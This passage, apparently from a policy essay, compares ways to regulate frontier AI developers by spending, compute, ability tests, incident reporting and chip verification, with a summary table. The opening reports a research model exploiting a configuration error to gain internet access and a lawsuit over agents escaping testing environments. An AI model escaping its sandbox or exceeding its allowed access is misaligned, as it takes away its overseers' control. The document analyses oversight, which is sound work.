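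These controls have interrupted OpenAI's work. Its monitors detected a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. It also held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

The weakness of this arrangement is that OpenAI writes the standards, runs the reviews and decides what to publish. On the day OpenAI described its controls, EconoTimes reported that California had sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which AI agents escaped their testing environments. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* argues that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past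 two years. ARI campaigns for stricter rules, but in describing its controls, OpenAI doesn't answer ARI's main point, that nobody outside the company can enforce these reviews.

A legal duty could start even before employees use a model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If a government adopted that requirement, it would need some way of knowing when such a run was happening.

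### Rules with other triggers

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, would regulate AI developers as whole companies. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. They compare AI developers to banks, where internal failures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, usually doesn't become more dangerous after it ships. AI developers also keep changing their products and how they use them, so company-wide rules suit them better than approval of each model. The duties could range from regular disclosure to supervision as strict as a nuclear power plant's. They could cover a developer's internal use of its models, theft of research secrets and sabotage by employees, none of which depends on a model's training compute.

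A company might try to stay below the threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already have ways to treat closely connected companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that such an attempt would be obvious.

Ball and Ramakrishnan give more weight to the objection that their rule would miss dangerous models from smaller companies. The objection is strong. By Epoch AI's figures, MiniMax and Zhipu AI together spent less than a tenth of the roughly $7 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in 2025, so each probably fell below the $1 billion line, even though the best open-weight models are only months behind the leaders. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the largest companies would still need rules of their own, but admit they don't have a very good answer for the rest.

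Tests of a model's abilities measure danger more directly than spending or compute does. OpenAI already uses them in its Preparedness Framework, which, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds. But if a dangerous result triggers new legal duties, a developer has a reason not to look for one, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out. A law can remove that incentive by making the tests compulsory, but it then needs another trigger, such as spending or training compute, to determine who must run them.

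Incident reporting does not require predicting which models will be dangerous. It can apply to developers of any size and shows regulators which safeguards fail in practice. OpenAI's employees can flag incidents for possible public disclosure, but disagreements go to the company's own Safety Advisory Group. A legal duty to report, with protection for whistleblowers, would make incidents harder to conceal. But reporting would do little about a failure that nobody noticed, and it would come too late if the first serious incident were a catastrophe.

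Governments could also build verification into the chips. A chip might keep a tamper-resistant record of its work, which inspectors could compare with the owner's declarations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that developers can get around compute-based limits by fine-tuning an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, 1% is about 3.3×10^22 FLOP, which a hundred H100s could complete in ten days. A mechanism that detected only very large runs would miss this fine-tuning. Chips already in use may lack the mechanism, and a country outside the agreement could make chips without it.

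| Approach | Trigger | Who checks | When it acts | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine size | Capacity of a site or linked sites | Regulators, using reports and satellite images | Before training | Large sites have many harmless uses |
| Company rules | Annual spending on AI research | Regulators and auditors | Throughout development | Smaller developers fall below the line |
| Ability tests | Results on dangerous tasks | Developers and outside testers | During or after training | Developers avoid looking, or the tests miss an ability |
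| Incident reporting | A failure or near miss | Regulators, with help from employees | After something goes wrong | The first warning comes too late |
| Verification in chips | Computation recorded by the chip | Inspectors | Before or during training | Old, foreign or altered chips escape it |

Incident reporting depends least on knowing where the large machines are. Company rules can also work without a map of data centers if companies keep honest accounts, though a map helps to check those accounts. For example, at Epoch AI's price of $38 billion per gigawatt, $1 billion buys a complete site of about 26 megawatts, so a developer that filled a 300-megawatt site with its own research could not plausibly claim to be spending less than $1 billion. Ability tests need no map if the developer has declared the model. Verification in chips needs a map most, because inspectors have to find existing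 chips before they can check or replace them.

The map matters most for finding developers that declare nothing. A secret state program or a company evading the law publishes no accounts, submits no models for testing and reports no incidents. Investigators would have to find it through informants, chip sales, power use or satellite images, and the last three work better when its machine is larger.
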